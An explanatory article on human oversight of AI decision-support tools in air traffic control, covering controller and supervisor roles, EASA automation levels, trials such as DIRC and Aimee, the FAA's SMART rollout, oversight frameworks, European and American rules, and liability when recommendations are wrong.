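# Human oversight of AI decision support in air traffic control: what controllers, supervisors, engineers and developers each do

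## Air traffic control, the people who run it and the AI tools they are given

Air traffic control is the service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart, in the air and on the ground at airports, and puts them in an order that runways and airspace can handle. An air navigation service provider runs it in a given airspace: NATS in the United Kingdom, for example, or the Air Traffic Organization of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The FAA alone handles more than 44,000 flights a day, with 5,500 in the sky at peak times, according to Eadicicco (2025), in *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?*

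Controllers have used computers for decades, and some of their prediction and warning software is itself decades old. Newer tools contain models that developers have trained on recorded data. These tools forecast traffic, flag aircraft that may come too close to each other, and in some cases issue a recommendation, an output that proposes an action such as a turn, a level change or a reroute. A person then accepts or overrides the recommendation. Keeping such a tool safe requires three kinds of oversight, usually by different people. Real-time oversight means judging single outputs as they appear, systemic oversight means following the tool's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight means checking that the organisation keeps to the rules.

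### The people in and behind the control room

Providers divide their airspace into sectors, blocks of air with sides, a floor and a ceiling. Sectors range from a few cubic miles at the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* Controllers must keep every pair of aircraft in a sector at or above the separation minima. Under radar, these are usually 1,000 feet vertically or 5 nautical miles horizontally, with the horizontal minimum reduced to 3 nautical miles near an airport. Separation is lost only when both distances fall short, so two jets may cross over the same point if they are at least 1,000 feet apart vertically.

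A controller is the licensed or certified person who keeps aircraft apart in one sector or at one airport. A busy high-altitude sector has two. The executive controller (called the radar controller in American centres) gives pilots instructions by radio, listens as they read each one back, and corrects any errors. The planning controller sits alongside and handles flights due to enter the sector in the next ten or twenty minutes, working out the level and point at which each will enter and whether the neighbouring sector will agree to change either. A good planner resolves problems before the executive controller has to deal with them. On a quiet night, one person does both jobs.

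Controllers rely partly on information that is not in any data feed. Ross Sagun, a former pilot and controller whom Eadicicco interviewed, said that stress in a pilot's or colleague's voice is a key signal that something is wrong. It is unclear whether AI can detect that stress.

The traffic flow manager compares the number of flights due in a sector or at an airport with the number it can take, and has no radio contact with aircraft. When too many flights are due, the manager holds departures on the ground, spaces flights out or reroutes them. In the United States, this work centres on the FAA's Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, and the larger facilities also have traffic managers. At the airline, a flight dispatcher, who plans and follows each flight together with the pilots, deals with the proposed change.

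The supervisor runs the room for a shift, opening sectors when traffic builds, closing them when it thins, assigning staff and deciding which tools are in use. If a prediction tool starts giving odd results, the supervisor can take it out of use within minutes. System engineers keep the radar, radios, displays and data links running and restore them after a fault. European rules call these engineers air traffic safety electronics personnel, or ATSEP.

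Neither of them is likely to know by the end of the shift why a model went wrong. The safety engineer and the AI developer are responsible for finding out, which takes weeks or months. The safety engineer analyses hazards, sets safety requirements and investigates whether the tool meets them. The AI developer built and trained the model, and often works for an outside supplier.

### Tools by how far ahead they look

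The tools are simplest to sort by time horizon, which largely determines who receives the output and how long that person has to think about it.

| Type of tool | Looks ahead | Who receives the output | Time to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow and routing | Hours, sometimes days | Traffic flow managers, then local facility managers and airline dispatchers | Minutes to hours |
| Arrival sequencing | Tens of minutes | Flow managers, planning controllers and approach controllers | A minute to several minutes |
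| Conflict detection and resolution | Roughly 2 to 20 minutes | Planning controller; executive controller for the nearer conflicts | Seconds to a minute or two |
| Safety alerts | Under about 2 minutes | Executive or tower controller; pilots, for systems on board | Seconds |

The last column gives orders of magnitude, not standards. An example shows why the figures shrink so fast. Two airliners flying head-on at the same level, each at 450 knots, close at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. Ten minutes before they would meet, they are 150 miles apart, and the planning controller has time to ask the next sector for a different level. Two minutes before, they are 30 miles apart, and the executive controller has to find a free moment on the radio, give the instruction, hear the readback and wait for the turn to take effect. When they reach the 5-mile minimum separation, they are 20 seconds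 from meeting.

Flow tools predict how many flights will enter each sector or reach each airport in each interval and compare that number with capacity. An arrival sequencer schedules landing times. Suppose two aircraft are both due to land at 14:05 and the runway can take one landing every 90 seconds. The tool puts one first and shows the controllers that the other must land 90 seconds later, by slowing down or flying a longer path.

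Conflict detection tools project each flight's path forward and check every pair of flights against the separation minima, which means 105 pairs in a sector with 15 aircraft. A resolution tool also proposes a manoeuvre, and must check the new path against all the other traffic.

Safety alerts mostly work by projecting aircraft's current tracks about a minute ahead. They come when the earlier stages have failed or had no chance to work, and even a timely alert may not prevent a collision. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Scientific American reported that tower controllers saw warnings on their screens at least 20 seconds beforehand and tried to notify both aircraft.

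Airliners carry a separate system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), that gives pilots instructions to climb or descend without going through the controller. Pilots follow these instructions even when a controller has told them to do something else.

### Learned models and the older software

Tools of all four types existed before machine learning entered the control room. NATS has for years used iFACTS, a program that calculates flight paths up to 18 minutes ahead from flight plans, radar and data on how each aircraft type performs. Engineers wrote its logic, so if it shows a conflict that isn't there, they can trace the error to a formula or a setting and correct it. Rule-based software can still have lasting faults. James Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory told Scientific American that TCAS is extremely successful but rigid, and tends to give false alarms when aircraft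 fly close together, which they do more often now than when engineers designed it in the 1980s.

The developer of a learned model chooses the data and the measure of success, and a training process adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs fit the data. The model can pick up regularities that no engineer wrote down, such as how steeply a particular airline's aircraft actually climb on a hot afternoon. But when it errs, there is no written rule for engineers to check. Its accuracy also depends on current traffic resembling the traffic in the training data. When the two diverge and accuracy falls, engineers call this drift. A test on a few chosen cases therefore proves less than it would for a formula, and engineers have to look at error rates across many cases and conditions.

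Some systems fall between the two kinds. The designers of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, derived its logic by optimising over a probabilistic model of encounters, and have run it through millions of simulated near misses. Scientific American describes it as informed by AI. But the resulting table of advice does not change after engineers compute it, so in service ACAS X behaves more like the old software than the new.

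### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI applications by how much work they take over from people. Level 1 applications assist a person. At Level 1A, which engineers call information automation, the software gathers or analyses information and the person draws the conclusions. At Level 1B, the software supports the decision by proposing what to do.

Level 2 is teaming. At Level 2A (cooperation), the software also carries out tasks, but a person directs it and keeps full authority. At Level 2B (collaboration), the person and the software work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks between them as the situation changes, and the person has only partial authority. At Level 3 (advanced automation), the software decides and acts, and a person steps in only when alerted (3A) or not at all (3B). EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only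 Levels 1 and 2.

On a plain reading of those definitions, the FAA's new SMART tool fits 1B, since it proposes reroutes and people decide on them. Aimee, a camera-based tower tool that NATS has tested at Heathrow, fits 1A because it points out what it detects and the controller decides how to respond. DIRC, a German research system that does part of the controller's job, fits 2B. A program such as iFACTS provides much the same service as a 1A tool, but EASA's guidance does not cover it because that guidance was written for machine learning.

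The level describes how a tool is designed to be used, but controllers may use it differently in practice. A tired controller who accepts every proposal from a 1B tool has in effect handed over the decision. The tendency behind this is what psychologists call automation bias, in which people follow an automated output or stop looking for problems it has not flagged.

### Trials in Germany, London and Singapore

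The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC) in LOKI, a four-year project that also produced an assistant for pilots. DIRC performs selected tasks on its own and coordinates with the human controller throughout on who does what, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. DLR reports that controllers working with DIRC in simulations managed up to 25% more traffic than the maximum workload now set for a sector.

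For a sector with a limit of, say, 40 flights an hour, that would mean 50. The increase is large, but the evidence for it is weak, because "up to" marks the best case, the traffic was simulated, and the organisation reporting the result built the system. A safety engineer would first want to know how often the team lost separation and how often the human had to correct DIRC, and a figure for volume doesn't show either.

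If DIRC stops, the human controller must handle 50 flights an hour alone in a sector that the provider rated at 40. Any fallback, meaning the procedure and equipment for when a tool is unavailable or not trusted, would have to begin with the sector already overloaded. If the extra capacity depends on DIRC, the safety of using that capacity does too, unless the provider can reduce the traffic quickly.

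Searidge Technologies, which NATS owns, built a more modest tool, Aimee, for airport towers. Fixed cameras cover the whole airfield, and the software combines their video with other data, including transcribed speech from pilots. It can check, for example, that an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway, and it alerts the controller to possible conflicts. The case for it is that a controller can look in only one direction at a time.

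Scientific American reported in 2025 that Aimee had helped to manage ground traffic and aircraft clearance in tests at Heathrow and at Singapore's Changi Airport. The article relies largely on Andy Taylor, chief solutions officer at NATS, which owns the tool's supplier. It gives no detection rate, false alarm count or comparison with controllers working without the tool. It also describes a possible future in which Aimee changes an aircraft's course itself, which would move it from EASA's Level 1 to Level 2 or 3. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot who teaches at the Florida Institute of Technology, warned that "if you start depending on automation, you lower your guard."

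A second British effort, Project Bluebird, is a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers built a digital twin, a running simulation of real airspace, in which AI agents learn to issue a controller's instructions. They eventually aim to hold live trials. An agent that does well in the twin has shown that it can handle the traffic the twin reproduces, but it is not yet clear how much of real traffic that covers.

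### SMART in the United States

Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) is the AI tool furthest into daily operation, though it is also the most removed from controllers' radio work with pilots. It began limited use on September 21, 2026, at the three main Washington-area airports (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* describes a cloud-based platform that runs alongside the FAA's existing systems and gives the agency and airlines a shared view of schedules, weather and capacity before flights depart.

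KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* reported that SMART's supplier is Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company whose similar product for airline dispatchers, Flyways AI, is already in use at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. The $875 million, 12-year contract covers both a replacement for the FAA's ageing traffic flow system and SMART, an enhancement within it, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. Many accounts give the full amount as the price of SMART alone.

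SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to make forecasts hours, days or weeks ahead. Its purpose is to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Officials also say it identifies "potential conflicts", which could be confusing because controllers use "conflict" to mean two aircraft about to come too close. Days before departure, the term can only sensibly mean too many flights scheduled to use the same airspace or runway at the same time.

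According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the AI output and forward proposals to the Command Center in Warrenton, which sends them to individual facilities, where local management decides whether to use them. Reroutes then go to the airline, which can also accept or refuse them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

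Accounts differ on who decides. In the Atlanta paper, local controllers accept the proposals, while the FAA refers to local leadership. Phillip Buckendorf, the supplier's chief executive, told KUNR that the traffic manager is "the decider". By December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was describing a tool that helps airlines find better routes for the flight plans they file. These accounts may all be true, but with four parties involved, each can assume that another has done the checking.

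Controllers still keep aircraft apart without using SMART, which Bedford says is separate from the systems in towers and en-route centres. So a bad reroute should not cause a collision by itself, but it could send more flights into a sector than its controllers expected, or route flights towards a storm that was forecast to be elsewhere.

Buckendorf describes the aim as the best path for every flight across the country. The results so far are much smaller. On November 10 the FAA said that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is three to four flights a day over 50 days, and about 30 hours of flying time in total. The FAA later put the total at more than 200 flights and said that one of them had saved an hour.

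Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 29 of its flights in Atlanta accepted SMART reroutes around weather on November 4, and that FAA facilities in the area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. These numbers come from the agency that bought the tool and an airline that backs it. A saving of 10 minutes depends on an estimate of how long the original route would have taken, and no independent body has published a check of that estimate.

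The 86% acceptance rate measures agreement, which could be high because the recommendations were good or because busy staff approved them with little scrutiny. The eight refusals might well be the most useful part of the record, if someone wrote down the reasons.

On December 1, Bedford told a House subcommittee that 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert because a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. He said SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find other routes. He may be right, and replaying the recorded traffic and weather from the day of the storm through the tool would test the claim.

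The National Air Traffic Controllers Association has neither endorsed nor condemned SMART. In a statement carried by WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), it said it had no part in the tool's design, testing or implementation and so could not speak to its effect on controllers. The union's absence is notable because SMART's process ends in a proposal to a control facility. Jim Starnes, government affairs director of the Professional Airline Flight Control Association, which represents more than 2,000 dispatchers, told the Atlanta paper that SMART's impact "remains to be seen". Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, called the tool a step in the right direction but doubted that it would do much about the FAA's shortage of thousands of certified controllers.

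Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whose district includes Reagan National, objected at the launch that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs". Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a talk with Bedford later eased some of his worries. On October 9, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), cites several sources who said that frontline staff had learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all.

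The lawmakers asked which AI models SMART contains, how it performs in severe weather or with degraded data, whether staff can override a recommendation after local leadership has accepted it, and where the FAA records such overrides. Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the programme. They feared that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. Generative models such as chatbots are known to do this, but the FAA describes SMART as predictive, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". Knowing which models SMART contains would show whether the fear applies.

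The FAA went ahead and extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres on November 10, day 50 of a 90-day evaluation it had planned to complete before nationwide use. Three days later, a nationwide ground stop of nearly five hours disrupted travel for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* attributes the stop to an FAA telecommunications problem, so the stop is not evidence against SMART, but it made the question of what happens when systems fail more pressing.

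Twenty-four House Democrats asked on November 24 what data had justified the expansion. According to CNA, their letter also cited claims that the FAA may have retaliated against staff who had warned that such a fast rollout was unsafe. The agency declined to comment to the press and said it would answer the lawmakers directly. The claims remain unproven, but they matter because oversight depends on staff being willing to report what they see.

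MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* covers the December 1 hearing, where Bedford said that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded it because aviation companies and other users wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, challenged the assurance that nothing changes for controllers. He said that labour groups would be confirming it if it were true, but "we are hearing the opposite". The controllers' union has not gone that far in its published statements. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, asked which benchmarks SMART had to meet before the FAA could extend it. Bedford named none, but pointed to a safety officer whom the agency had placed in the project and repeated that the tool runs apart from controllers' systems. Under the original plan, the evaluation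 had 19 days left.

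## Deciding who answers for what before a tool goes live

Several people handle each SMART reroute, and public accounts disagree on whose decision it is. A provider can settle this before the tool goes live by writing down what each person will see, what they may do about it and whom they must tell. Otherwise, investigators may have to work out after an accident whose decision it was.

### Three layers and one loop

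*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for this work, which grew out of a 2025 seminar in Germany of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. The framework starts by separating the task from its oversight. The task is to keep traffic safe and moving with the tool's help. Oversight means deliberately watching how the tool performs and stepping in to reduce risk. One person can do both. A controller is doing the task when using a recommended turn to solve a conflict, and overseeing the tool when checking whether that turn is safe.

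The three layers of oversight differ in what people can change. In the real-time layer, they can halt, modify or override a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, they can recalibrate, redesign or retrain the tool, or change the procedures and staffing around it. In the compliance layer, they enforce regulations and contracts, for instance by ordering the provider to have a model retrained.

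People in every layer repeat the same steps, differing only in how fast they do so. They monitor the tool, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor again to see what effect the intervention had.

Suppose a tool recommends letting a freighter climb above a crossing jet. The jet is at 32,000 feet and their paths meet in four minutes. The tool predicts that the freighter, now passing 28,000 feet, will climb at 1,500 feet a minute and cross 2,000 feet above the jet. The controller sees that the freighter is climbing at only 1,000 feet a minute, which would put it at the jet's altitude just as the paths meet. She rejects the recommendation, turns the freighter and watches the turn take effect, all within about a minute. Weeks later, a safety engineer finds in the logs that the tool overestimates this aircraft type's climb rate on hot days, judges how dangerous the error is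 and asks the developer for a correction. The compliance officer then checks whether the provider recorded and assessed earlier reports of the same error.

The controller in this example cannot repair the model. She can only affect how it performs on the next hot afternoon by reporting the problem to someone who can repair it, so how the layers of oversight communicate needs as much planning as the layers themselves.

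Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims, each harder than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the tool fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person notices wrong outputs while the tool appears to be working. In synergy, the person and the tool together do better than either would alone. A provider should state which of these it expects of its controllers, because a controller who has trained only for handover may never have practised spotting a plausible but wrong recommendation.

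### What each role sees, decides and reports

An appendix to the framework applies it to air traffic control, as an illustration rather than a study of a working centre. Some of its claims are generous to the industry. For example, the researchers write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control, but cite no evidence. The appendix is still a useful first draft of how to divide the work, which the table below arranges by role. The researchers group system engineers with safety engineers, but the table separates them because restoring a service and analysing a hazard are different jobs.

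| Role | Sees | May do | Must do | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Alerts, predicted paths and recommendations for one sector, alongside radar and flight data | Accept, change or reject a recommendation; stop relying on a function | Keep aircraft apart; compare outputs with other information | Suspect outputs, to the supervisor and affected neighbouring sectors |
| Supervisor | Load on each sector, status of tools, controllers' reports | Split or merge sectors, move staff, take a tool out of use | Keep workload manageable; notice errors that recur across sectors | Incidents and recurring errors, to engineers and managers |
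| System engineer | Equipment status, data feeds, fault logs, downtime | Switch to a backup and restore service under agreed procedures | Keep the system running; diagnose technical faults | Fault reports and logs, to the safety engineer and developer |
| Safety engineer | Incident reports, error trends, replays of recorded traffic | Call for tests, restrictions or design changes | Analyse hazards; turn controllers' complaints into technical requirements | Findings, to the developer, supervisors and compliance officer |
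| AI developer | Logged inputs, calculations and outputs, with controllers' responses | Change and retrain the model | Find out why the model fails; test corrections | New versions, test results and known limits, to the provider's engineers |
| Compliance officer | Audits, incident reports, gaps in records | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend a system | Check practice against regulations and internal rules | Shortcomings, to managers and engineers; evidence, to the regulator |

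Controllers' and supervisors' authority overlaps in a way the table doesn't show. Gaube and colleagues give both the authority to disable a malfunctioning system, but elsewhere they make activation and deactivation the supervisor's decision. They also say that oversight can fail because of unclear responsibility between the two roles or controllers' workload.

Suppose two controllers in different sectors each get three false conflict alerts in ten minutes. Both ignore them and assume that the supervisor knows. The supervisor's display shows how busy each sector is but not how many alerts the controllers have dismissed. Hearing nothing from the controllers, the supervisor assumes that nothing is wrong, and nobody follows up on the six alerts.

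A short written rule would prevent this. It could let any controller stop using the function at their own position without permission, require them to tell the supervisor at once, and let the supervisor decide whether the whole room stops using it. Exactly how the rule divides these decisions matters less than whether the controller and supervisor both know it.

The same problem can arise outside air traffic control. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an imagined hiring system, they found that two official overseers could each leave the job to the other. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They asked for four things, including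 a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. Grading exams is very different from controlling aircraft, but controllers have even less time to work out what their role is.

Gaube and colleagues also place supervisors in the systemic layer, where their job is to keep testing the tool and look for errors common to several sectors. In a busy hour, staffing and traffic will take priority over this slower work, so the provider needs to give supervisors time for it away from the desk or assign it to someone else.

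### Testing the roles against four conditions

A table of duties doesn't show whether people can carry them out. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet:

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
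- Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and follow through.
- Fitting intentions are the aims that suit the role, above all wanting to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that doesn't work a "pseudo-option", because it gives a person no causal power. They also apply the term to the right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default.

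Controllers have strong causal power over recommendations for their own sector, since nothing happens until they speak to the pilot. They may have less power over decisions made upstream. For example, if staff can't override a SMART reroute that local leadership has accepted, the controller who receives the flight is not overseeing that decision. Controllers have mixed epistemic access because they know the traffic well but usually can't see how a learned model reached its output. Heavy workload and fatigue weaken their self-control. Their intentions are rarely in doubt, although fear of blame can make them reluctant to act on those intentions.

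A supervisor can withdraw a tool from the whole control room but learns of its errors mostly second-hand. Staffing problems compete for the supervisor's attention, and withdrawing a tool may cause delays that managers will notice. Even overseers with the power and knowledge to intervene can lack the intention to do so. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme. Staff could in theory reject automated debt notices and understood enough to do so, but managers wanted volume, and many staff approved the notices without proper review. A provider that judges supervisors mainly on delays risks a milder version of this problem.

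System engineers have the power to restore a service and usually the training and motivation to do it well. They have more trouble knowing when a tool's output is wrong, because their monitors are built to detect equipment faults. A learned model that has drifted may run without a technical fault while its forecasts get steadily worse. Unless someone gives the engineers a measure of accuracy, they can confirm only that the software is running. An engineer on call for several systems at night may also lack the attention to do more.

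A safety engineer's knowledge of the tool depends on what it records. Gaube and colleagues suggest logging intermediate steps such as the wind estimate, the aircraft performance figures and the calculations for each waypoint. Without these records, an engineer can establish that a predicted path was wrong but may never learn why. The job usually attracts people who want to find hazards, and it allows time to think, but an engineer who can only advise may lack the causal power to stop a manager from launching on schedule. The provider can fix that by requiring the engineer's signature before release.

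Developers have the most control over the model but know the least about what happens in the control room. Their logs may show that controllers rejected 40 recommendations last month, but not that 30 of those would have sent aircraft towards a thunderstorm that the tool couldn't detect. Commercial pressure can also give a supplier different aims from the provider's, especially if the contract ties payment to delivery dates and doesn't cover errors in service. Tight deadlines can prevent even a careful developer from completing the tests they think necessary.

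Compliance officers may have the strongest formal power, since they can demand evidence and suspend a system. But they depend on records that others produce, and they need enough technical knowledge to recognize a poor test even when the report on it is long. Gaube and colleagues recommend separating compliance from operations, which protects the officer's freedom to act and the officer's motives, neither of which is protected when the officer reports to the manager in charge of the launch.

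The four conditions are a philosophical proposal, not a finding from accident data. Sterz and colleagues define them as all-or-nothing, but real overseers meet them to varying degrees. The conditions are most useful for finding the weakest part of each assignment before launch. No role in the table meets all four for the whole tool, so safety depends on information getting from the person who notices a problem to the person who can correct it.

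### A duty without the means

The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), from a European research project, reviews an assistant that forecasts how complex en-route traffic will become, so that staff can prepare. The UK Civil Aviation Authority, which did this part of the review, found that the assistant seemed to show no confidence range or other measure of uncertainty. The assistant also had no mechanism for detecting drift and did not account for differences in procedure between, for instance, London and Scottish airspace. The reviewers noted that liability currently falls on the controller who makes the decision.

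Suppose the forecast for a sector is 28 flights an hour and the limit is 32. If the forecast is usually within 3 flights of the true number, the sector has room to spare. If drift has widened the usual error to 8, the true number could be 36. The screen shows 28 in both cases. A controller or supervisor who relies on it can ask for fewer flights but has no reason to, so they have causal power without epistemic access. Telling them to "monitor the tool" makes them responsible for noticing the drift without giving them a way to detect it.

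The review shows how easily a design can leave a controller liable for an error the controller cannot see. It is not evidence of harm to real traffic, because the assistant ran in a shadow environment, apart from live operations, and the developers had the chance to correct some of these faults later. The provider could display the forecast's usual error, assign an engineer to check that figure and give the supervisor a threshold for withdrawing the tool.

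The EDPS describes this happening in Polish job centres, which used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In practice, many advisers could do little except pass on the algorithm's decisions.

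### European rules, in force and proposed

The main binding law for a European provider is Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which covers air traffic management and air navigation services. It requires the provider to have a safety management system, an organised process for finding and controlling risks. A provider that plans to change its operational system, such as by adding an AI tool, must assess the safety of the change and notify the national authority, which can review the change before it enters service. The SafeTeam Consortium's reviewers conclude that the provider should be responsible for validating and approving an assistant under its existing safety management system. The provider cannot leave that job to the supplier, even if the supplier knows far more about the model.

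The same reviewers found that national authorities had no dedicated certification route for tools that only advise on traffic complexity. Authorities give certification more priority once a tool moves beyond advice into safety-critical decisions. This is reasonable if people treat the output as advice, but if they follow it routinely, the tool gains influence while still receiving little scrutiny because it is labelled "advisory".

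The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to air traffic control indirectly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. But Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in certain regulated products, including some in aviation, from most of the Act's direct requirements, including Article 14. Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components, including those for air traffic management. Article 14 will therefore affect control rooms only through the aviation rules that are adopted.

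The 2026 Omnibus came into force on July 27 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay probably matters less to air traffic control than to most sectors, because new duties for its providers depend on when the aviation rules change.

Those rules are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a consultation draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the Act's high-risk requirements. The draft offers guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reported that it covers Level 1 and Level 2 applications, which would include a system like DIRC.

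EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Its rulemaking document lists Regulation 2017/373 and the regulation on controller licensing among the rules affected. Until the EU adopts such changes, providers can use the first proposal to prepare, but regulators cannot enforce it.

EASA also opened a third version of its AI concept paper for comment until August 12, 2026. The draft guidance extends to Level 3 (advanced automation) (EASA, 2026). A provider should not read that as permission to run a sector without a controller.

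### American rules

The FAA is unusual because it both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation safety. A separate office within the agency oversees its Air Traffic Organization, but both answer to the same administrator. A European provider must normally satisfy an authority outside its own management.

The FAA's internal orders set binding duties for staff, whichever tool they use. Order JO 7110.65, the controllers' main rulebook, requires them to give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts, so a controller cannot cite a tool's recommendation as a reason for putting separation second. Order JO 7210.3, which covers running facilities, makes supervisors responsible for keeping track of traffic and conditions, helping controllers and deploying staff.

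The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing ways to assure the safety of AI, and it creates no duties for a controller or supplier. One of its principles is to distinguish models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Another is to avoid describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with people and organisations.

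The newest document is Order 1351.41, the AI policy of the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026). It covers the department's own use of AI, including the FAA's, but not tools that regulated companies use. It therefore covers SMART but not the similar product that the same supplier sells to airlines. The order is dated August 26, 2026, but its effective date is still written as "July XX, 2026", so it is unclear when it took effect.

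The policy requires human oversight of a tool in every phase from design to disposal, and processes for monitoring accuracy. It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as human safety or critical infrastructure. Whether SMART qualifies depends on how heavily its users rely on it. The department's chief data and AI officer normally approves new and high-impact uses, but must delegate approval of the FAA's uses in line with the agency's independent legal powers, so in effect the FAA can approve its own tools.

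SMART may not have met the department's commitment to "involve stakeholders early and often before AI is deployed", because the controllers' union says it was left out. The policy doesn't define stakeholders, so this alone doesn't prove a breach. But a definition that included airlines and left out the staff whose sectors receive the rerouted flights would be hard to defend.

### Who is to blame when a recommendation is wrong?

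Vendors and agencies, including SMART's supplier, tend to say that the human decides. The Department of Transportation's definition of human-centred AI holds staff accountable for "AI-assisted outcomes". There is a good case for holding people responsible, because software can't lose a licence or answer questions at an inquiry, and operations manuals already name the people who make each decision. A controller who could blame the tool might also check it less carefully.

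The formula works less well when the person has no practical way to judge the output. The SafeTeam Consortium's reviewers describe a "liability gap" in which developers, providers and controllers have not agreed how to divide responsibility if an assistant contributes to an incident. For now, the controller bears that responsibility by default.

*ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper for the annual conference of the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), sets out the federation's policy that a controller's responsibility should fall as automation increases and the ability to intervene shrinks. IFATCA would not hold controllers accountable for incidents caused by inaccurate data that they couldn't verify, or for a loss of separation that results from an automated system's resolution advisory.

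IFATCA represents controllers, so it has an interest in the outcome. It also concedes that each state's legal system, not its own policy, determines who is responsible. Its insistence that AI must only support controllers and never replace their decisions creates a tension, because a provider could reply that if the decision remains fully the controller's, so does the responsibility. IFATCA's best answer is that a right to decide is of little use without the information to decide well. The traffic forecast exposed the same gap between the power to affect an outcome and access to the knowledge needed to judge it.

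The most troubling case is a controller who rejects a recommendation and then loses separation. IFATCA expects that the controller would almost certainly be held liable in practice, even if following the advice was optional. Suppose a controller thinks a recommended turn is 60% likely to create a new conflict. Rejecting the turn is safer, but accepting it would better protect the controller's career if the organisation excuses people who follow the tool and blames those who overrule it. Such a policy would punish controllers for the oversight that the provider relies on.

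Another option is to move liability to suppliers. IFATCA notes that the legal question could then become whether the technology was defective rather than whether a person was negligent. This would give developers a stronger reason to prevent errors, but a defect in a learned model may be hard to prove. For example, if a supplier promises that 999 of every 1,000 recommendations will be safe, one unsafe recommendation in 1,000 would not break that promise. The air navigation service provider also chose where to use the tool and how much traffic to run with it, so it should keep some of the responsibility whatever the contract says.

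The EDPS warns that adding a person to an automated process should not deflect accountability for the system's decisions. It argues that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and build effective oversight on that assumption. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers could become scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations.

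The EDPS writes mainly about decisions on people's rights, such as benefits and jobs, and expressly offers no legal interpretation, so a provider could fairly question whether its warning applies to air traffic control. But the warning doesn't depend on the overseer's status. Controllers are highly trained and have far more authority over traffic than a Polish job adviser had over a profiling score, but a controller who sees only "28 flights" still knows no more about the forecast's error than a novice does.

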